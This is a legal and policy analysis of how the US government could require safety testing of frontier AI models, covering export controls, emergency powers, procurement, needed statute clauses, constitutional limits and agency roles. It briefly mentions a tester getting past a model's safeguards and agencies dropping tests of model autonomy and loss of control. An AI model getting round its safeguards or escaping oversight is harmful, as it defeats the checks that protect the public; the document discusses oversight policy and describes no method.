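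The government and Anthropic agreed that a tester had got past some of Fable's safeguards, but disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, gave the government's account. He said that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the weakness, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He also said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

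Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before the company released Fable, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, restricting only Anthropic's models did little for security. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the directive. Anthropic's suspicion that officials were punishing it is understandable, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Officials who had just watched someone defeat Fable's safeguards might reasonably have started with Fable. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of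 the administration denied any connection between the dispute and the directive.

A published test would have let outsiders compare the two companies' models. But Commerce acted before the agencies could have set up the classified tests Trump had ordered ten days earlier. Just Security suggested the simpler remedy of public guidance on what the threat was and what a developer had to do to remove it.

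Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them. The episode showed that Commerce could take a model off the market in an evening, but export controls do not themselves require developers to have models tested. Commerce could probably impose that requirement indirectly by licensing a model on condition that CAISI test it first. The developer would then have to wait for the test before releasing the model to foreign customers. It would need no licence to serve American customers, so it could serve them without waiting if it knew who they were.

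### Is using a model remotely an export?

The answer depends on what the government thinks is leaving the country. It could be the model's weights, the ability to use the model, or the particular answers the model produces.

Weights are the easiest case because they are a specific piece of technology, and a company that sends a copy to a foreign customer has clearly transferred it. But people who use a hosted model never receive the weights. Within Anthropic, a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein notes that these employees could include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

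Letting someone use a model is much harder to describe as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer, even in California, the release counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's own country. But the bureau explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but doesn't see the weights, design or source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

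Commerce could reply that heavy use eventually does reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model very many questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot conversation a controlled release.

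A theory based on the model's answers is more promising for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model might write such information on request. In an example from another Just Security article, a user in a restricted country gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. That user would then have received the controlled information itself.

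Even if a court accepted this argument, it would justify controls only on certain answers. Commerce restricted both models entirely, including their help with recipes and homework. To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This is evidence against any government claim that existing law already covers such use, because the House would have had less reason to pass the bill if it did. The evidence isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency believes it has.

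These arguments make the directive look weak as a control on ordinary use, but they give the government a reasonable case for controlling model weights and some specific answers from models. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, but Anthropic restored the models a week later, which may leave a judge with little reason to decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, though a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

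Commerce could strengthen its legal authority over model weights by adding them to the public control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have done this, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The export regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, so export controls may be least useful for models whose weights have already been published, which are the hardest to withdraw.

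### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict many dealings with foreigners after he declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury uses it for most economic sanctions. The Act suits AI better than export controls in one way, because the President would not have to argue that a conversation with a model is a shipment of technology. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services.

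The President can also use the Act to demand records of the transactions it covers. Order 14110 used emergency powers to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024. The government could learn from such reports that a foreign model existed, but not how dangerous it was.

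The Act's main limit is that it concerns foreign dealings. If an American developer offers a model to American customers, the President would struggle to find a foreign transaction to block, and requiring the developer to run a safety test would be even further from the Act's purpose. Trump could try to use Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. The Harvard Law Review considers the order a poor fit because it was aimed at imports and directs agencies to determine which countries or people are adversaries.

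An exception known as the Berman Amendment also prevents the President from using the Act to restrict "informational materials". Congress had books, films and similar works in mind. A model's answers are usually text, so a developer could reasonably argue that the exception protects those answers. Legion Legaltech has already made a version of this argument in court. Export controls contain a narrower exception for material the owner has already published widely.

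In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise the President to impose tariffs, which makes ambitious uses of the Act riskier. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports, but the Court did not read that word as including a power to tax. The ruling does not affect ordinary sanctions, so a President could still block a hostile foreign laboratory from using an American model. It would weaken any claim that a power to regulate foreign transactions also lets him make American developers run tests at home.

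### Federal contracts

The government can ask for much more when it is the customer, because the developer agrees to the terms in exchange for the business. The President could tell agencies, through OMB, to buy only models that CAISI had tested, much as OpenAI suggested that Congress should. A contract could require the developer to supply its own test results, provide a version of the model with the safeguards off, pay for new tests and wait for the findings before installing the model.

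Trump has already used purchasing terms to influence what AI models do. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A security test would be easier to define than neutrality, and an agency that plans to put a model on its own network has an obvious reason to check whether the model is safe there.

Officials face legal difficulty when they use a contract to control the rest of a company's business. The President's general authority over purchasing comes from a 1949 law meant to make government buying economical and efficient. Several federal courts blocked Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19 because they thought it exceeded that authority. A President could fairly safely require tests of the models that agencies use, but also requiring a vendor to test every model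 it sells to the public would risk the same legal challenge.

Some companies could decline to sell to the government. A large cloud provider would lose a great deal of money by doing so, but a laboratory that makes its money from consumer subscriptions might lose very little. The rule could also hurt the government. If CAISI were slow, agencies would have to use older models to look for flaws in their networks while attackers used the latest ones.

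### Supply-chain designations

Officials also have a harsher purchasing power: they can exclude a supplier as a security risk. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to the Brennan Center, it did so after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court when the export directive arrived in June.

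The main defence statute on the subject covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or insert something harmful into it. An American supplier that openly disputes contract terms is an unlikely example. Officials might have a somewhat better case against a developer that refused a security test, since an untested model could contain a hidden weakness. But they would still have to explain how an adversary might exploit that weakness, and the refusal alone is poor evidence of that.

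A designation also wouldn't get a model tested or keep it from the public. It is useful to officials mainly as a threat, because a company that loses its federal contracts may also lose private customers who work for the government. Using that threat is risky for a testing programme. Developers who expect punishment for disagreeing with officials have a reason to share only what the law requires, and CAISI gets much of its access because they currently share more than that.

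### What the powers add up to

Officials are already using some of these powers together. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (July 2026) observed that oversight was increasingly happening through existing authorities and informal coordination. A President who wanted to go further could demand test results under section 705, make CAISI testing a condition of federal purchases, and send is-informed letters only to developers that refused to cooperate. Most large developers would probably comply.

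The arrangement would be much less reliable against a company that sold nothing to the government, checked its customers' nationality and was willing to sue. Officials could make that company hand over existing test results, but they would have no clear power to make it run a new test or to stop it from releasing the model to Americans. Order 14409's disclaimer of licensing doesn't affect this, because only Congress could grant those powers.

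| Authority | Hand over existing information | Give officials access to the model | Run new tests | Halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes, while the Act is in force | Arguable, as an inspection of property | Doubtful | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | Doubtful, through a compulsory contract | Doubtful | No |
| Export controls | As a condition of a licence | As a condition of a licence | As a condition of a licence | Yes for sending weights abroad; doubtful for remote use; no for American users |
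| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about foreign transactions | No | No | Foreign transactions only, with an exception for informational materials |
| Federal purchasing terms | Yes, from companies that want the contract | Yes, from companies that want the contract | Yes, for models the government buys | No, but agencies can refuse to buy |
| Supply-chain designation | No | No | No | No, but officials can exclude the supplier from covered government work |

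## What a new statute would have to say, and the limits courts would set

A President can tell officials to ask developers for a test, but only Congress can make it unlawful to refuse one. Congress would also have to set the fines, pay the testers, provide a route to the courts and decide what happens to state laws on the same subject. *Constitutional Collision*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, notes that the administration's 2026 national AI framework (which is separate from the secret testing framework) rejects a new federal rulemaking body and relies on existing agencies. Those agencies would mostly work from statutes that Congress wrote long before frontier models existed.

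### Stretching an old law

The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the emergency powers law does not authorize tariffs, because its words "regulate" and "importation" "cannot bear such weight." Using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require testing would similarly stretch that section's language about reports and inspections.

Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for an action of extraordinary economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under a decades-old law. The Court had earlier used the doctrine to block student loan cancellation.

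A quarterly report on training runs would probably survive a court challenge, because section 705 expressly covers reports and answering a questionnaire takes a developer little effort. A compulsory test is harder to defend. The developer would ask for an earlier case in which officials had used the Act to make a company experiment on its own product, and if the government had none, it would be in much the same position as when it defended its tariffs. A condition on release would have almost no chance, since section 705 contains no power to delay a sale.

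The justices' votes are harder to predict than the result of the tariff case suggests. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Chief Justice Roberts in using the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, and the three dissenters thought the statute clearly enough allowed tariffs. Roberts also wrote that emergency laws are not exempt from the doctrine, but that passage had only three votes and doesn't bind lower courts. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may reshape delegated power well beyond trade, while the doctrine's own future remains unsettled. An administration could spend two years in court before learning how the justices would rule.

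Judges also defer less to agencies than they once did. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Suppose the Commerce Department decided that "inspecting" a company's property includes running its model for three weeks with the safeguards off. Before the ruling, a court would have accepted that reading if it was reasonable. Now a judge would decide what the statute means, and could consider the views of the department's experts without having to follow them.

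*Loper Bright* left Congress a way around this. If a statute expressly authorizes an agency to define a term, courts check that the agency stayed within that authority and gave good reasons. Congress could delegate definitions that will soon need updating, such as "substantially modified", but it should write the duty itself into the statute.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that a system of government approval would need new legislation. They work for organisations worried about dangerous AI and consider such a system sound policy, so they had good reason to welcome a way to create it under existing law.

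### What the statute needs to contain

| Clause | What it must settle | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which developers and models must take part, using a measure that companies can check themselves | A developer learns that the law covers its model only after releasing it |
| Duty | Whether the developer must submit the model, wait for a finished test or pass it | The developer hands over the model and releases it the same afternoon |
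| Testers' powers | Access with safeguards off, help from the developer's engineers, and whether testers may hold the weights | The developer offers an ordinary chat window and calls it access |
| Deadlines | When the clock starts, how many extensions officials get and what happens when time runs out | Officials block a model by never finishing the test |
| Penalties | Fines that grow with revenue, and court orders against developers that refuse | A rich company pays the fine and skips the test |
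| Appeal | Which court hears the case, how fast, and whether a restriction stays in force meanwhile | A company gives in because it can't afford to wait |
| Trade secrets | What officials may keep, share and publish | Developers hold back what testers need, or sue after a leak |
| Updating | Who may raise or lower the thresholds, and how quickly | Cheaper training methods put dangerous models outside the law |
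| State law | Which state duties the statute displaces, and from what date | Companies and states spend years in court over which rules still apply |

The statute could say that a covered developer must give CAISI access to each covered model at least 30 days before deployment, and may not deploy it until CAISI has reported or the 30 days have ended. That wording avoids the ambiguity over "participation" in S. 2938. Congress would still have to decide what happens after a bad result.

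The statute would need to set fines as carefully as the duty itself, because a flat $1 million a day would barely affect the largest developers. Some members of Congress want required tests backed by penalties. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The clause for updating thresholds is easy to get wrong because a number looks so precise. The Institute for Law & AI advised California to have a capable body regularly update which models its policy covered. The FRONTIER Act only partly does this, because its threshold can move in only one direction. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking will be too slow for AI, even under a good statute. Congress could let the agency change a threshold immediately and take public comments afterwards, with the change lapsing after six months unless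 the agency finished a full rule. The statute would also need a principle to guide the changes, such as the risk of mass casualties, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress give an agency unlimited discretion.

The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly an override by Congress. The override would be hard to use, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It would have to pass a law, which the President could veto, and the President may well be the person who wanted the model restricted. An expiry date on every restriction would protect companies better, since the restriction would end without Congress having to act.

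### Are weights or outputs speech?

Even a clearly written statute must comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A developer fighting a release rule would argue that its model is speech, meaning either the weights or the text the model writes.

Both sides in the argument over weights draw on a 1990s dispute about Snuffle, an encryption program written by Daniel Bernstein. The government's arms-export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it, and a district court agreed with him that the licensing rules restricted his speech. Mark and Scher note that the appeals court did not extend protection to machine-readable object code and that its ruling isn't binding precedent.

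Weights look much more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that humans don't write weights and can't read them. Leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin to interpret a medium-sized model.

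Another Lawfare article treats large language models as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. On that view, a law restricting them would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The article acknowledges that this is contestable, and it seems to confuse what a model is made from with what it communicates, since people can't read a model as they can a dictionary, even though both are made from words.

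In February 2026, a federal appeals court considered a closely related issue in Defense Distributed's eight-year fight with New Jersey over the right to distribute designs for 3D-printed guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not shown its own code to be expressive. If other courts follow, a developer that wants to publish weights would need evidence that they express something to somebody, which would be difficult to produce because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody understands.

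The argument about outputs is stronger. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two established rights. Americans have a right to receive information from any source, so it matters little that a chatbot has no rights itself. Companies also have a right of editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently upheld for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barthold thinks this right covers a developer's choices about training data, alignment goals and guardrails.

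The justices may not extend *Moody* that far. The Nation (2024) reported that Justice Barrett, in a concurring opinion, asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide what is "hateful". Dean Ball, who opposes heavy regulation, read the opinions in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* and doubted that the First Amendment would do much to stop onerous AI rules.

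Both rights would still matter if officials used a testing law to shape what models say about politics. A law forbidding models to criticise the government would fail on any of these views. A safety test is different because it measures a hazard. The *Lawfare* article on safety laws compares it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. The article predicts that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

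The comparison works better for some dangers than for others. The law can treat a model's breaking into a network or disabling its own monitoring as conduct, but a model that explains how to culture a pathogen is conveying information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice as a restriction based on the content of speech, though it upheld the ban. A biological release rule could therefore face a tougher standard than a cyber rule, which is unfortunate because delaying a release does the most good in biology. The government would still have a decent chance of winning, since preventing an epidemic is about as strong an interest as it can claim.

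### Licensing a release

If a court did treat models as speech, a release condition would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts dislike prior restraints even more than punishment after the fact. Mark and Scher say a secrecy rule for AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to judge a licensing system for models under the rules for administrative restraints, which are easier for the government to meet.

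Those rules come largely from film censorship. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a censorship board could hold back a film only briefly and had to go to court itself and prove its case there. The court then had to decide quickly. The Supreme Court relaxed these demands in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) for permits that don't depend on content, provided officials apply standards clear enough for a court to check. Here too, a cyber test would be easier to defend in court than a biological one.

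A rule that makes developers wait, with no end date, for permission to publish weights would be vulnerable under *Freedman*. The film cases forbid open-ended waits, even though such a rule makes sense as safety policy. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for officials to either allow publication or ask a court to block it. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, and officials had 30 days to test it plus one optional 30-day extension, they would have to act by 30 April. If the court then had 30 days to rule, the developer would have an answer by 30 May.

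Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that Congress should build such protections into any licensing system even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is good advice, mainly because the protections give the system a chance of surviving if courts decide that weights are speech. If courts decide otherwise, developers still get written standards and a quick hearing, which they ought to have anyway.

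The drawback of this insurance is that a judge with no training in biology would have to weigh partly classified evidence within a month. If the government carried the burden of proof, uncertain evidence would favour releasing the model, which is a serious risk if the model might help someone start an epidemic. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the government to prove only that the model exceeds a published danger threshold, rather than that a disaster is likely, but the courts might not accept this lighter burden.

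Thorlin (2026) contends in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. He is clearly right about an agency acting alone under an old statute, but the path looks wider for Congress. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American platforms. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's security reasons. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for the regulation of AI.

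The TikTok ruling suggests that the justices will give real weight to a specific danger that Congress has studied and documented. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and the law targeted a company under a foreign adversary's control. An American laboratory publishing its own work is a more sympathetic challenger. For open weights, the statute should therefore name the danger, set out the evidence for it and apply only to models that cross the threshold.

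### Making companies publish results

Courts usually review disclosure laws more leniently, because a company that must publish facts can still say whatever else it likes. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that this leniency has become less dependable. The most lenient standard, *Zauderer*, named after a 1985 case, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, and most laws survive it. Under a middle standard for commercial speech, courts ask whether the law demands more than it needs to. If a court decides that the disclosure isn't commercial speech, it applies strict scrutiny.

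Recent decisions in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, show how a safety law could be judged under the wrong standard. The court upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019. Since then, courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that it forced businesses to give opinions.

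Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. But he applied the middle standard instead of *Zauderer*, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free speech claim. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in June.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require developers to disclose facts instead of judgments. A testing statute could require a developer to publish how many novices completed a laboratory task with and without the model's help. A requirement to announce that the model "poses a catastrophic biological risk" would be much easier to challenge, since experts disagree about what such results mean. Similarly, a company would have little basis to object to publishing a safety framework it already has, but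 it may object if the government tells it which risks to discuss and how to describe them.

Congress could avoid much of the free speech problem by having CAISI publish its own findings. The government would then be speaking for itself, and the developer could reply or stay silent. OpenAI's blueprint would instead require the developer to publish, which creates a free speech dispute with no obvious benefit.

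### Searches and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of business property as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when police demand their guest records. The Court allows inspections without that step in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but is unlikely to add a young software industry to the list. A testing statute should therefore let a developer challenge an unreasonable demand before a judge before any fine starts. Requiring the judge to rule within days would keep the delay short.

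The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, which can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of data it had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for data it had promised to keep secret, but not where the company knew the disclosure rules when it submitted the data. Congress should therefore specify in advance what CAISI may publish, and not promise to keep any of that information secret.

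A developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) in reply. There the Court held that the right to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for a farmer's property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A model that crosses a danger threshold is closer to the pesticide, at least where safety results are concerned. The comparison gives much less support for making a developer publish the weights or the training method, which a test doesn't require anyway.

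### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The change helps supporters of binding rules, especially Maria Cantwell, whose committee would handle a bill directing NIST to write standards. But sponsors must reintroduce every unfinished bill in the new Congress. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

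A general rule that models must pass a test before release looks unlikely while Trump is President, because his order disclaims licensing. Required evaluation with a short emergency power is more plausible. Republicans including Obernolte, Hawley and Moran have already put their names to several bills that would create federal duties or shutdown powers. Another large incident could make both parties willing to go further.

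State law may be harder to settle than testing. Trump's executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" asserts broad authority to override state AI laws in favour of a light national standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), considers the effort far from certain to succeed in court. An essay from the Harvard Law Review objects that the order seeks national uniformity by pressuring courts and agencies instead of through legislation. The order assumes that differing state rules burden interstate commerce too heavily, a theory from the early internet that courts have been reconsidering.

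If that strategy fails, the White House and the companies will need Congress to displace state laws, which gives Democrats bargaining power. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, so the companies should want a deal more as they start to comply with it. But many Democrats like the state laws and may prefer no deal to a weak one. Among existing proposals, the FRONTIER Act would displace some state rules, while the SAFE AI outline would let states go further.

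One reasonable compromise would reserve model testing for the federal government, because 50 states can't each demand a company's weights, and leave whistleblower protection and enforcement open to the states. Federal law would displace state law only once federal testers were at work. If the parties can't agree even on that, Congress could still pass a bill like Obernolte's to write CAISI into law, though developers could go on refusing its tests.

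## Which agencies would run the tests

Several federal agencies would have to share the testing because none has everything a testing programme needs. Developers already work with CAISI, but it has little money and no power over them. The Commerce Department's export bureau forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it doesn't test models. In June 2026, President Trump replaced the division of duties among agencies that he had inherited from President Biden.

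### CAISI's record

CAISI has a small staff, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their makers intend. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason.

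The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes all of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations as published, which is doubtful because some covered unreleased models. CAISI did publish an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Axios noted.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing, but the halt was not complete. NIST's web page for CAISI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the press reported the instruction. The halt may therefore apply mainly to American models, the ones a testing law would cover.

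It is harder to tell how useful the tests have been. According to Transformer, the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK's AI Security Institute found and none that CAISI found. Developers choose what goes into those reports, and some of CAISI's findings may be too sensitive to publish, so their absence is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

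CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced it off the market in June 2026. Transformer concluded that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among Trump's advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. CAISI had only a minor part in the discussion, even though it belongs to the department that signed the order.

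CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Transformer includes half of a two-year loan and puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, with the British budget almost six times that. Both comparisons imply British spending of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. If each CAISI employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

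CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Companies deciding whether to submit an unreleased model for testing may reasonably be unsure who will run CAISI when the results come back.

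### The bill to put CAISI into law

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a Commerce Secretary could remove them as easily as Howard Lutnick rewrote them in 2025. Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously, would write those duties into law.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte himself called this insufficient. Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House limit on how much such bills may authorise. The authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

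The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too. A cap could do as much harm as a small budget, because the queue for testing depends on how many qualified people CAISI has.

CAISI's supporters include people close to Trump. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants Congress to authorise CAISI, give it more money and protect its mission from changes of government. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) also calls for CAISI to have ways to influence other agencies. This matters because even a bigger CAISI would depend on the NSA and the Energy Department for secrets it doesn't hold.

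The bill orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. Their concern is sensible, but moving an office takes time and tends to drive out staff, and CAISI can't spare many.

### What changed between October 2024 and June 2026

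National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, divided testing by type of danger and made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main point of contact for developers. If the institute or another agency found that a model could seriously threaten public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend fixes.

Order 14409 deals only with hacking. It reduced the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to a consulting role, with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead. The Federal Register text doesn't name the Energy Department or the health agencies, but the lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate".

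| Task | October 2024 memorandum | Order 14409 and CAISI's current list of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, although other agencies designed the voluntary framework |
| Unclassified cyber, biological and chemical tests | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA | NSA, whose director also decides which models are covered |
| Nuclear tests | Energy Department | No named lead |
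| Classified biological and chemical tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, starting with a plan | No named lead |
| Tests of how far a model acts by itself | AI Safety Institute | No named lead |

The NSA was already supposed to run classified cyber tests in 2024. Its director now makes the decision that follows from them, in consultation with other officials. CAISI kept its unclassified work, but its list of duties no longer includes "system autonomy", the memorandum's nearest term for loss of control. An administration worried about AI agents escaping would probably want to restore that duty.

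On 5 June 2026, three days after signing Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that "rescinds and replaces" Biden's, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to the Secretaries of the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, but not to the Secretaries of Commerce or Health. The list of addressees is weak evidence of each agency's role, but it is consistent with the general movement of AI testing away from Commerce.

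### A civilian or an intelligence lead

White House officials were still fighting in June over who should review new models and how much the public should see, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told Politico that the company was pleased with Order 14409 but would press Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI.

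According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), Lehane's argument was partly practical: CAISI already had "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that companies wouldn't know when a model had crossed the NSA's threshold, or how much scrutiny would follow.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in being evaluated by a small, friendly office with no power. But its practical point is sound, because testers depend on developers' cooperation. The disagreement was also mild. Sam Altman said that the order "gets the balance right".

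The administration bases its case on the claim that advanced AI is a national security matter requiring coordinated action. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to defend military and civilian government networks. If that is the purpose, the NSA is a natural choice, because it employs many people whose job is to break into computers and it knows which methods foreign hackers already use. CAISI might establish that a model can exploit a certain flaw, but the NSA is more likely to know whether a foreign army is using it against American power stations.

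This argument is persuasive only for cyber tests. Skill at intercepting communications doesn't help an agency judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. An agency put in charge of all the testing because it was good at hacking could easily neglect biology.

Developers also have a reason to be careful with the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. It can use an unpatched flaw for spying, but the software's maker needs to know about the flaw to fix it. In 2017, hackers published an exploit that the NSA had kept for its own use, and other attackers built it into WannaCry, the malware that disrupted British hospitals. A model that finds thousands of flaws would make the conflict between spying and fixing software much bigger. Foreign customers might also distrust a model that an American spy agency had handled before its release.

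In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects instead that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models have crossed it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. They already have secure facilities and work for the agencies involved, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

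The proposal would add some time and cost, but it's a good way to catch technical errors. It would protect less against political pressure, because these centres rely on government sponsors. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its benchmark is wrong.

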